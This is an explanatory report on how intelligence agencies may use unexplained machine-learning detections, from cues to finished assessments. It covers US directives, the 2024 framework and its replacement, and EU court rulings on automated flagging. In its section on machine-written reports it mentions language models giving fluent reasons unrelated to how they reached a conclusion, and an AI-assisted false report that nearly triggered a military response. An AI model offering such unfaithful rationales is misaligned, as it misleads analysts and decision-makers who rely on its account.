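# Using unexplained machine detections in intelligence: from cues to finished assessments

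## Cues, finished assessments and detections no one can explain

Intelligence agencies use machine-learning models to search satellite images, intercepted communications, and travel or financial records for things that would interest their analysts. These models learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and their output is usually just a box on an image, a name on a list or a number between 0 and 1. With many of the most capable methods, nobody who uses the output can say why the model flagged one case and not another. Such a flag is an *unexplained detection*, even if testers have measured the model's overall error rate.

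Agencies hold far more data than their staff can read, so they want these detections. They are also wary of relying on them, because an intelligence judgment can lead to an arrest or an air strike, and somebody has to be able to account for that judgment. A common compromise is that agencies may use an unexplained detection to direct a satellite or an analyst to look at something, but not to support a finished judgment or justify action against a person.

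### From a cue to a finished assessment

Accounts of intelligence work usually describe a cycle. Decision-makers say what they need to know, agencies gather data and turn it into usable form, analysts interpret it, and the results go back to the decision-makers, who then have new questions. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) lists the stages of intelligence work as collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. In practice, people constantly return to earlier stages (an analyst halfway through a draft will ask for another image), but the stages help to describe where a model is used.

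Detection models are mostly used in processing, but their first effect is often on collection. *Tipping* means using a detection to alert an analyst, and *cueing* means using it to point another sensor at the same place or target. The result of either is a *cue*. For example, a radar satellite, which works through cloud but gives a coarse picture, might detect something metal in a field. An operator then orders a sharper optical image of the field on the next pass. This order is sensible even if nobody has a view about what the object is. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a public account of how the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency applies AI to imagery and maps, gives the purpose as finding things in the data and providing "tip-off and alerts to systems, collectors and analysts".

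People outside the agency may never hear of a cue. The agency circulates raw reporting more widely, such as the text of an intercepted call or an informant's account, with little interpretation, and leaves the reader to weigh it. A *finished assessment* is an analytic judgment, with sources and stated uncertainty, that goes to decision-makers. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for writing one. A minister who reads an assessment normally can't see the underlying records and has no time to ask for them.

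### The launcher and the courier

Two invented cases show why it matters what an analyst can do with a detection. In the first, a model searching satellite images of a mountainous border draws a box around a long vehicle parked beside a shed and labels it "possible missile launcher", with a score of 0.87. In the second, a model analyzes several months of phone records from a city and labels one phone's user a probable courier for an armed group, also with a score of 0.87.

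The launcher is hard to find but easier to recognise. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief, an American national security news site, that a traveller's face fills about eighty percent of the camera's view at an airport passport gate. The objects that NGA looks for fill about 0.02 percent of an image taken from space, he said, and their owners are trying to hide them. Once the model has drawn its box, an imagery analyst can zoom in on the shed and see either the launcher's wheels, cab and long tube or a logging truck.

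Either way, the analyst now has the image. If she writes that a launcher stood at that site on that date, the image is her evidence, and a colleague who doubts her can open the same file. Her judgment doesn't depend on the detection, so it would stand even if someone deleted the model and every record that it ever ran. This is a *checkable detection*, one that a person can confirm or reject by looking at the underlying data.

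The analyst who receives the courier score can also open the underlying data, which consists of thousands of lines of times, durations, cell towers and other people's numbers. No single line identifies a courier. The pattern behind the score may be spread thinly across all of them, and a delivery driver, or somebody with a sick parent two towns away, could make the same trips and short calls. After looking, he knows little more than that the model gave this phone 0.87. Finding nothing suspicious does not clear the phone's user either, whereas an empty field would rule out the launcher. The score is still the evidence, which makes it an *uncheckable detection*.

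The two models could be the same kind of neural network, equally opaque to their builders. Nobody can say why the imagery model drew its box, but that hardly matters once someone has looked briefly at the image. Checkability depends on the claim and the available data, and hardly at all on how the model works inside. Checkability can therefore change with either. If the launcher may be an inflatable decoy, the image confirms its shape but not whether it is real. If a surveillance team follows the phone's user and sees him hand over a package, the handover becomes the evidence and the score is no longer needed. The best argument for allowing cues from uncheckable models is that a cue can lead to something a person can check.

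Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British government's defence science laboratory, makes a similar distinction between puzzles, which have well-defined answers "(that we can check)", and mysteries, which arise from human behaviour and may have no answer that an analyst can know. The launcher is a puzzle. The courier is a mixture of the two, because whether this man carries messages is a matter of fact, but an analyst has to infer it from his behaviour.

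A rule that treats detections as cues does not cover what the model fails to flag. Even with the launcher model, no one has checked the images it did not flag. An analyst who confirms ten boxes has learned only about those ten. If she then writes that there are no other launchers on the border, she is relying on the model's *detection rate*, the share of real targets that it flags, whether or not she mentions it. Intelligence services already face a version of this problem. Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, summarise a 2016 official review of how GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, intercepted communications in bulk. GCHQ chose which communication links to collect from, filtered out the traffic least likely to be useful, and ran queries on the remainder. Analysts then read only the results they judged most promising, so they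 never saw most of the material. Babuta and colleagues warn that AI used in work on individual subjects could screen out relevant details of a case because those details did not matter statistically in older data.

### Five uses of a detection

The compromise becomes clearer as a ladder of uses, each with more riding on it than the one before.

| Use | The launcher | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Redirect a sensor | Order another image of the shed | Collect more data on the phone |
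| 2. Direct an analyst | Move the image to the top of a queue | Ask an analyst to study the phone's records |
| 3. Circulate a labelled machine report | Send out the box and its coordinates, marked as unreviewed machine output | Send out the number and its score, marked the same way |
| 4. Support a finished judgment | Tell ministers that launchers have moved to the border | Tell ministers that the group runs couriers through the city |
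| 5. Act against a person or target | Strike the vehicle | Detain the phone's user |

It is usually accepted that a model may redirect a sensor or direct an analyst on its own, but that its output alone must not lead to action against anyone. The uses between these are less settled. A labelled machine report shows where it came from, but its recipients may use it in ways its senders did not intend. They may quote it in their own assessments or feed it to another model, and the label may be lost in the process.

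A bar on using unexplained detections in finished judgments can be strict or weak. A strict bar keeps the detection out of the judgment. This changes nothing for the launcher, where the judgment no longer relies on the detection, so the rule affects only detections like the courier score. A weaker bar, the *sole-basis rule*, allows the score as long as the judgment does not rest only on it. The effect of this rule depends heavily on what counts as other evidence. For example, an analyst might go looking because of the score and find that the man once shared an address with a suspect's cousin. That may be corroboration, but if a week of looking would turn up something similar about a fair number of people in that city, it adds very little to the score of 0.87.

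The lowest tier, redirecting a sensor, also has different consequences in the two cases. Taking another image of the shed uses satellite time, whereas redirecting a sensor at the phone's user means that the state watches a particular person more closely because of a number no one can explain. Babuta and colleagues point out that European courts have long treated collecting and retaining personal data as capable of infringing rights, whether a human or a machine examines it. They add that a small intrusion by a machine can result in a larger, mistaken one if bad analysis leads to the wrong action. So this tier may already need a justification when the target is a person, even if it looks harmless when the target is a truck.

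### Four levels of understanding

"Understanding a detection" can mean several things, and arguments about black boxes often slide between them.

The most limited kind is knowing the model's *tested error rates in similar conditions*, meaning its detection rate and its *false alarm rate*, the share of non-targets that it flags by mistake. Conditions matter because a launcher model that did well on summer images of desert may do badly on snow. *Pioneering a New National Security*, GCHQ's 2021 paper on the ethics of AI, gives the example of software for spotting malware, which becomes less effective within a few years unless someone updates it. Babuta and colleagues want agencies to test tools in live operational use and to agree on standard terms for telling operators about error rates. An analyst cannot work out from error rates alone how likely it is that a flagged phone belongs to a courier.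 The analyst also needs the *base rate*, the share of all phones searched that belong to couriers.

The *known conditions of failure* come next. Testers may have found that the imagery model confuses launchers with logging trucks, or that the phone model gives high scores when several family members share a handset. An analyst who knows this can discount a particular flag without knowing what produced it, but only if she can tell whether the condition applies. She may not be able to tell whether a handset is shared.

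People who ask for an explanation usually want *a reason for this particular output*, such as that the box is there because of the tube along the vehicle's back, or that the score is high because the phone comes on only near border crossings. An analyst can argue with such a reason, as long as it actually led to the output and was not composed afterwards to sound right. Chris Baber, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, thinks an explanation should cover not only the algorithm and its data but also why the system reached its decision and what that decision implies for people's beliefs and actions.

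The analysts also differ in their *ability to reach the finding without the model*. The imagery analyst can do so by looking at the shed, but the phone analyst needs another source, such as a surveillance team or an informant, that can establish what the phone's user does.

An agency can have some of these without the others. The imagery analyst can reach the finding unaided without knowing anything about the model's error rates or the reasons for its output. The phone model might have excellent, carefully measured error rates and nothing else. An agency that demands "explainability" without saying which of these it wants could spend heavily on explaining launcher detections, where explanations would make little difference, and still lack a second source for the courier.

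### Where the compromise comes from

The clearest record comes from Britain. In 2019 GCHQ wrote, in about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?*, that AI could augment human judgment, but only if risks such as bias and a lack of transparency received adequate attention. It also commissioned the study by Babuta and colleagues from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. They drew what they called a crucial distinction between using AI to find content worth showing to a human and using it to detect or "predict" suspicious behaviour. They saw clear benefits in the first use. They judged predicting what an individual will do neither feasible nor desirable, at least for counterterrorism, because attacks are rare, so there is little historical data, and attackers fit no consistent profile. They instead favoured "augmented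 intelligence", in which software gathers information from several sources and flags items for an analyst, who treats the output as one more source.

The courier score falls on the wrong side of their distinction, though perhaps less clearly than a prediction of violence would, because couriers are presumably more common than bombers and more regular in their habits. Babuta and colleagues also report evidence against their own position. Since the 1950s, studies in many fields have found that statistical forecasts usually beat unstructured human judgment. If that held here, an analyst's review might make the score worse. They reply that overall accuracy rates mislead when the question is about one individual, and that assessments of violence risk do better with some professional judgment than with statistics alone. That reply is fair for an assessor who knows the person's history, but weaker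 for an analyst who has only a score and ten thousand phone records.

They thought a black box might add no risk in certain uses, but that when a system draws conclusions about individuals, it may be unacceptable for its users to know nothing about the factors behind the output. They also noted that an operator who routinely defers to the machine has in practice automated the decision, whatever the official procedure is.

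GCHQ's 2021 paper adopted the augmented intelligence model, which has software flag significant conclusions for an analyst to review and "does not automate any action as a result". Where a system draws conclusions about individuals, those conclusions should be "part of a wider evidence base" that the analyst uses to reach an overall judgment. This comes close to the compromise, with two differences. First, GCHQ does not bar the output from a finished judgment but asks for other evidence alongside it, which is closer to a sole-basis rule. Second, part of GCHQ's case is that the software was not yet sophisticated enough to make independent decisions about people. That objection weakens as models improve, unlike the objection based on accountability, which GCHQ also raises.

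GCHQ also makes an exception for speed. Defences against cyber attack often have to respond almost instantly, and GCHQ observes that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for someone to confirm its decision. The exception is easier to accept because the firewall acts on a network connection, not a person. But the argument from speed could apply just as well to a launcher that may fire within minutes. A critic writing in about:intel found the whole framework vague and wanted something concrete that rested on human rights. The complaint has some force when applied to the tiers, since GCHQ never says how much other evidence is enough.

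In 2022 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, published a study of analysts working with machine learning. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* reports that the study found potential for these tools in triage, the sorting and ranking of data for human attention. The study also found that how analysts handle the output depends heavily on their setting, and that technical work on explanation tends to focus on the mathematics. These findings support using machine detections as cues, but do not by themselves set a limit on using them in finished assessments.

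The US evidence is about practice. NGA reports that its models direct analysts to abnormal activity in near real time, and it plans a service that will continuously offer options to the managers who task satellites. Both are uses of detections as cues. But the agency also says that detections from Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project, flow into many other military platforms, and it intends to supply computer vision models for use on autonomous systems. These uses go beyond tipping and cueing, and NGA describes no rule against using a detection in a finished judgment. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always looks for a positive identification that is "not just based on one source", but he was describing good practice as a targeting officer of almost 36 years' experience, and he added that he trusts imagery on its own.

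The compromise is drawn from what agencies say they do, from GCHQ's conditions on conclusions about individuals, and from the separate rules that govern intelligence reports and decisions about people. None of these bodies sets out the five uses or states a flat rule that an unexplained detection may serve as a cue but may never support a finished assessment.

Those rules should show where the lines are, and in particular whether a launcher that an analyst has seen is treated differently from a score that no analyst can check. Whether analysts keep to those lines depends on what they do in practice, for example with a score of 0.87 when the deadline is in ten minutes and the surveillance team is busy elsewhere. Even a line that everyone respects could be in the wrong place. If tested error rates are good enough to justify sending a satellite over a shed, someone still has to decide whether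 they could ever be good enough to justify detaining the phone's user, or whether detention always requires a finding that someone can reach without the model.

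## What the rules allow in an intelligence report

Finished assessments in the United States must meet the nine tradecraft standards in *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) wrote this directive, usually called ICD 203, for all US intelligence agencies. Even in its amended form, it doesn't mention artificial intelligence or forbid analysts to use an unexplained detection. But analysts have to describe what a judgment is based on, which is much easier for the launcher than for the courier.

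ICD 203 covers only analytic products, so it applies when somebody writes for a reader, but not when an operator redirects a satellite or an analyst reorders a queue. Martin's *AI and expertise*, which the CIA published under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret events because they cannot watch a missile site themselves. A minister therefore cannot check any of the assessment, and the standards partly make up for that. If the analyst passes on a machine's score that he cannot check either, the minister is also relying on the machine and may not know it.

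### Describing a model as a source

The first standard concerns the quality and credibility of "underlying sources, data, and methodologies". ODNI says an analyst might describe a source's accuracy, age, access, validation, motivation and possible bias, the technical details of collection, and possible deception, among other things. For the launcher, the imagery analyst gives the satellite, date and resolution, and adds that it could be a decoy. She could leave out the model because her judgment doesn't depend on it.

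In the courier case, the phone records are the data and the model is the methodology. The phone analyst can report the model's test results, which are a form of validation, and the date of its training data, which shows how current it is. Testers may also know which groups it wrongly flags. But he can't offer anything like an informant's access. A case officer can ask an informant how he knows that a man is a courier, and a reader can weigh an answer such as "I saw him take the bag." Still, ODNI offers its list only as examples, so an honest account of a well-tested model could probably meet this standard even if it gave no reason for the particular score.

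Other standards are harder to meet. ODNI says products should separate intelligence information from assumptions and judgments, and it defines a judgment as a conclusion drawn from underlying information, analysis and assumptions. The score of 0.87 fits that definition, though it looks like information because it arrives from a system, much as an intercept does. An analyst who lists it among his facts has presented a conclusion as a fact. He has also assumed that the model works in this city as it did in testing, and the judgment would have very little support if that were wrong. ODNI wants products to state an assumption when an argument depends on it and to explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong.

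Products should also assess plausible alternatives. The phone analyst can write that the man may be a delivery driver or have a sick parent, but he doesn't know whether the model has already allowed for such people. If its training data included many delivery drivers, mentioning them should hardly lower anyone's estimate that the flag is correct, but if it included none, they might account for most of the flags. The imagery analyst can look at the image to check whether the object is a logging truck.

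Analysts must also explain changes in their judgments. If the score falls to 0.60 the next month, the analyst can't tell from the number whether the man changed his habits or an engineer retrained the model.

In ICD 203, which matches words to percentages, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. A score of 0.87 justifies that phrase only if testers have shown that about 87 percent of the phones with that score, among phones like those searched, really belong to couriers. Engineers often call such a number a confidence score, but ODNI uses "confidence" to mean how far an analyst trusts the basis for a judgment, and it bars analysts from combining a confidence level with a likelihood in one sentence. "Very likely a courier (87 percent confidence)" breaks that rule, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the analyst has strong evidence.

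If the agency bought the phone records or found them in open sources, the analyst also has to follow ICS 206-01, the December 2024 standard for citing open-source material. A citation lets a reader trace the records but doesn't explain how they led to the score.

ODNI's directive supports using an uncheckable score and describing it properly at least as well as it supports excluding it. ODNI wants analysis to draw on all relevant information, and tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". If the courier model is accurate, an analyst who leaves out its score because nobody can explain it has left out relevant information. Analysts also apply the standards in a way that suits a product's purpose and "production timeline", so a report due in ten minutes may describe its sources in less detail. ODNI sets no minimum level of detail.

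### Who answers for the judgment

Proposals to add AI to the tradecraft standards go back several years. The *IC Fact Sheet* (2023) from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology and security policy group, called for standards on using generative AI in finished intelligence. In 2024 McMahon argued for revising ICD 203 to specify who is accountable for an analysis that AI helped to produce. If the courier assessment turned out to be wrong, the fault might lie with the analyst who relied on the score, the manager who cleared the report, the engineers who trained the model, or the official who approved its use in that city.

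A separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, gives part of an answer. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, and a later technical amendment took account of the new president's executive orders. Under ICD 505, staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis they derive from AI, so nobody can blame the model. But the directive doesn't specify whether the analyst, the manager, the engineers or the official is accountable for an inaccurate output. It leaves each agency to set up its own process for deciding that, so McMahon's proposal would still add something.

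Staff must also be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace an AI finding "when appropriate". The imagery analyst does this whenever she opens the image. The phone analyst has the same authority but almost nothing on which to base a decision. He may reject the finding scored 0.87, but he has no better reason to reject it than to reject the one scored 0.91 below it on the list.

ODNI also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. An agency may withhold the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods. The courier score clearly needs a notice. The launcher case is less clear, because a person has examined the image but nobody would have done so without the model. If that counts as substantial influence, a great deal of imagery reporting will carry a notice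 and readers may stop noticing it. But a notice would be most useful on claims like "we have found three launchers on the border", because readers who aren't told that a model chose where to look may assume that someone searched the whole border.

Several of ICD 505's less prominent requirements would help the phone analyst more than the watermark would. Agencies must register and audit each model, keep testing it for unexpected shifts in performance, and keep its outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. With good records, he could at least find out whether retraining explains the drop to 0.60.

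### "Solely", "principal basis" and "significantly influences"

ICD 505's rules on risk relied on the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden White House issued in October 2024 alongside National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), its policy on AI in national security. The framework has come closer than any other US text to a rule on machine detections in finished assessments.

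Under the framework, agencies could not produce and disseminate reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without clearly warning readers of this. The clause was listed among prohibited uses, but in effect it required disclosure. It was weaker than a ban on using AI output as the sole basis for a report, since agencies could still issue such a report with the warning.

The framework also had a category of "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt only with extra safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create significant risks to security, rights, safety or privacy. The White House presumed that certain listed activities were high-impact whenever AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome. One was classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other national security threat, in order to inform decisions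 that could affect the person's safety or liberty. Another was using AI as "a sole means" of producing and disseminating finished analysis.

| Test | Consequence | The launcher | The courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" | Warning to the reader | Applies to an unreviewed box; stops applying once an analyst has confirmed the launcher | Applies to the score alone; arguably stops applying once the analyst adds the shared address |
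| "Principal basis" | Extra safeguards | Applies to a strike on an unreviewed box; stops applying once the image is the basis | Probably applies, even with the address |
| "Controls or significantly influences" | Extra safeguards, by presumption | Doesn't apply, unless AI is the sole means of producing the finished analysis | Applies, probably even after surveillance has replaced the score as evidence |

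The word "solely" works well in the launcher case but badly in the courier case. Once the analyst adds that the man shared an address with a suspect's cousin, the report no longer rests solely on AI, and the reader could lose the warning. "Principal basis" avoids this problem because it depends on how much weight the score carries. However, someone has to judge that weight, and in practice it may well be the analyst who wants to publish the report.

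The "significantly influences" test concerns causes, whereas the other tests concern evidence. A report might classify a man as a courier because a surveillance team saw him make a handover. If the team would not have followed him without the score, then on an ordinary reading the score significantly influenced the classification. The test can therefore apply to a score used only as a cue, which conflicts with the usual compromise.

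None of the tests mentions whether a person can check a detection, although that difference largely explains why the launcher does better under them.

The safeguards required agencies to test a high-impact system in realistic conditions, document how it might fail, train its operators in its limitations, and reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without weighing other evidence. These requirements covered tested error rates and known conditions of failure, but the White House did not require agencies to explain each output or have a way to reach the finding without the model. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would unacceptably impede critical operations.

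British analysts also have common standards, maintained by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office in the Cabinet Office, along with a scale of probability words. "Highly likely" covers roughly 80 to 90 percent on that scale, so it is as easy as in Washington to mistake a score of 0.87 for a judgment of "highly likely". The nearest thing to a public rule on AI is probably still GCHQ's 2021 condition that conclusions about individuals form part of a wider evidence base. It limits how an analyst may reach a judgment, which gives the man in the phone records more protection than the US framework did, provided that the cousin's address doesn't count as a wider evidence base. The US framework did more for the reader, because it limited what an agency could send out without telling them.

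### What replaced the framework

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was NSM-25's companion document, so its duty to warn readers and its high-impact category almost certainly no longer apply.

The status of ICD 505 is less clear. It was meant to advance NSM-25's goals, but the president did not name it. Under section 3(e), agency heads must update their existing policies after new guidance appears, which suggests that those policies continue in the meantime. If so, ICD 505 still requires agencies to notify recipients about AI-influenced data, but its section on risk refers agencies to a framework that no longer applies.

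Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. There was no sign of a published version by early October. The policy may exist but not be public, and NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September directs officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents that are not statutes, so anyone looking for the policy may need to search under another name.

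Under NSPM-11, the policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as is appropriate, including memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget. That memorandum also defines high-impact AI by whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, so the policy may well keep that test. The test might then cover the decision to detain the phone's user but not the assessment that came before it, because it was written for civilian agencies, which don't write finished intelligence.

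NSPM-11 contains nothing about analytic products. The White House requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It does not require AI to be explainable. The 2024 framework did not require an explanation for each output either, so the two administrations differ less on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

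Supporters of the change mainly argue that agencies need to adopt AI faster. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". CIA director John Ratcliffe argued more generally that there is no risk-free approach to new technology and that the agency can't wait for one, as DiMolfetta reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also describes, without much alarm, a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

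The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 offers only token support for civil liberties and gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

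The argument from speed has some force against the high-impact safeguards, which involved impact assessments, independent evaluations and annual inventories, but very little against the warning on machine-only reports, which only requires an analyst to write one sentence. EPIC's complaint also holds for finished assessments, because NSPM-11 gives an analyst no advice on whether to use the courier score or how to describe it.

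### Labels and machine-written reports

Agencies have meanwhile begun to send out reports with no human author. Since June 2025, NGA, the US imagery agency, has had a "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) label, which allows products that no person has touched to circulate with a warning. The 2024 framework permitted this practice, which is the third of the five uses of a detection (circulating a labelled machine report).

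A label marking a product as unreviewed machine output creates a separate tier only if it comes with conditions on use, such as a rule that nobody may cite the product in an assessment, or choose a target from it, until an analyst has reviewed it. Without such conditions, the label exempts the output from the review that would otherwise come before publication. Imagery is the least risky place to try such labels, because recipients who doubt that a labelled object is a launcher can check the image themselves. They could not do the same for a score that rates how likely someone is to be a courier.

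The CIA has used AI for more than detection. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'—and eventually run teams of AI agents* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a conference on 9 April 2026 that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. Ellis's remarks, as Defense One recounts them, don't establish whether humans were involved, whether the report was a finished assessment or raw reporting, or whether it was distributed outside the agency. If a model did produce and send out finished analysis on its own in 2025, the framework would have called for both a warning and the high-impact safeguards.

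Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" will not do analysts' thinking but will help to draft key judgments and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. That distinction is hard to maintain, because key judgments are the conclusions at the top of an assessment and the part a busy minister is most likely to read. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that these models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. An analyst can see that the courier score of 0.87 comes without reasons, whereas a language model will readily supply fluent reasons that may have had nothing to do with how it reached its conclusion. A draft could therefore appear to meet ICD 203's requirement for coherent reasoning without explaining how the model reached its judgment.

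In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. The report was false, and its producers had used AI, according to sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The 2024 framework, which was still in force, required a warning only on reports that rested solely on AI outputs. If a person had added even one source of their own, that rule would have allowed the report to go out without a warning.

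## What the law allows against a person

ICD 203 and the other standards for intelligence reports mainly protect the reader. The man whose phone scored 0.87 will never see the report, so his protection has to come from data protection law, police law and constitutional rights. European law is the most developed in this area. It usually lets the state flag people by machine as long as a human is involved before the flag counts against them, and most of the argument is about what that human must do.

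### Flagging airline passengers

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking, with the itinerary and the contact, payment and baggage details. Under *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive, airlines send these files to a passenger information unit in each EU country. Before a flight lands or takes off, the unit automatically searches the files for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. It may compare them with databases, such as lists of wanted people, or run them against "pre-determined criteria", which might describe a booking pattern that traffickers favour.

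Under Article 6 of the PNR Directive, a person must review each match individually, "by non-automated means", before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Article 7 bars the police from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, or significantly affects them, "only by reason of" automated processing.

The review clears many people who were wrongly matched. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), the EU's highest court, cited official figures for 2018 and 2019 in which reviewers found that at least five out of six matched people had been wrongly matched.

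Reviewers can do this easily for some matches. If the software confuses a passenger with a wanted man of the same name, an officer can compare dates of birth and passport numbers, so the match is a checkable detection. A match against criteria is more like the courier score, because the officer can confirm that the passenger paid in cash and booked a one-way ticket, but not that he is a trafficker. Still, the officer, unlike the phone analyst, knows which pattern the passenger fitted and can look for an innocent reason.

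### Why the court objected to self-learning systems

The 2022 judgment *Ligue des droits humains* arose from a Belgian human rights group's challenge to Belgium's PNR law. The court upheld the Directive only by reading it narrowly. A unit may pass on a match only if reviewers find something that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The criteria must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt, and reviewers need clear, objective criteria of their own.

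The judges also held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. Their second reason was that artificial intelligence is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. That could make an individual review pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court, especially if he wanted to show that the match was discriminatory.

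The court accepted a system that was wrong at least five times out of six, because officers could weed out the errors, but objected to one whose matches nobody could explain. This is nearly the reverse of the usual compromise, which requires no explanation for a detection that only directs attention. The court required an explanation at the first tier, before anyone outside the unit had heard of the passenger.

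Its reasoning is convincing for the courier score, since an officer who sees only 0.87 has nothing to review. It is less convincing for detections that can be checked. If an opaque program suggested that a passenger was a wanted man travelling under a misspelt name, an officer could confirm or reject the match with a passport number, without knowing what produced it. Discrimination is harder to deal with, because an officer who correctly confirms one match can't see whether the program flags travellers of one nationality far more often than others. Auditors could find that by testing thousands of matches, even if they couldn't explain any of them, but their results would help a regulator more than a passenger contesting his own match.

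Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment forbids. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, an academic commentary, reads the passage as an attempt to limit the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. A post on Verfassungsblog (2023), an online forum for constitutional lawyers, calls the passage ambiguous and suggests that machine learning may still help set criteria under very strict conditions. The court's formal rulings, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *CJEU Case C-817/19*, don't mention artificial intelligence, but they uphold the Directive only as the judges interpreted it.

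Read narrowly, the court's wording would let a unit use a model that engineers had trained once, tested and frozen, because the model would no longer change without human review. But a frozen neural network is no easier to explain than one that is still learning, so the court's concern about opacity would remain. A unit might avoid the problem by using machine learning to find patterns in old cases and having staff write the useful ones down as rules. A reviewer could read those rules, although the unit might catch fewer traffickers with them than with the original model.

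The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, was still urging national legislatures to amend their PNR laws almost three years after the judgment, in *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). It reads the judgment as requiring that the facts and evidence used to target travellers be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before the unit runs its search.

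### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice dealt with a different weakness of tiers in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank made the decision.

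Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the refusal counted as the decision, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on it. The applicant would then have no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and the credit agency wouldn't have to.

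The same thing can happen when an agency passes on a detection as a cue. Suppose an intelligence service sends courier scores to the police, marked "for lead purposes only", and the police detain nearly everyone who scores above 0.85. On the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the service has made the decision, despite the label. *SCHUFA* goes further than the 2024 US framework's "principal basis" test, because its test depends on how another organisation uses the output. A service that wanted to avoid being treated as the decision-maker would have to track what its recipients did with the scores. The judges didn't specify how strong the reliance must be, so a police force that detained 60 percent of the people above the threshold would be a harder case.

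In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had actually led to the result, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might help.

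Engineers can often produce that sort of answer for an opaque model by changing the input and running it again. They might find, for example, that the courier score falls to 0.40 if the phone is no longer switched on near the border. This would give the phone's user something to dispute, but it would not show that people who switch on their phones near borders are likely to be couriers.

### How far EU law reaches intelligence agencies

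These judgments don't directly govern most intelligence work. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the GDPR doesn't apply to activities outside EU law. *SCHUFA* also concerned a private contract, where a court can more easily ask for reasons than in a counterterrorism case. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice held that states may not use data collected under the PNR Directive for general monitoring by their intelligence services. That ruling limits how the services can use PNR data but sets no rules for detections from their own data.

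An earlier case, *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, 2020), is closer to the courier's situation. The court considered a French law that made telecoms companies run automated analysis on their customers' phone and location data to detect terrorist threats. EU law applied because the companies had to process the data. The judges allowed the analysis when a state faced a serious threat to national security, but they required a person to re-examine each positive result before anyone took a measure that adversely affected the individual. They gave real-time collection of that individual's phone and location data as one example of such a measure.

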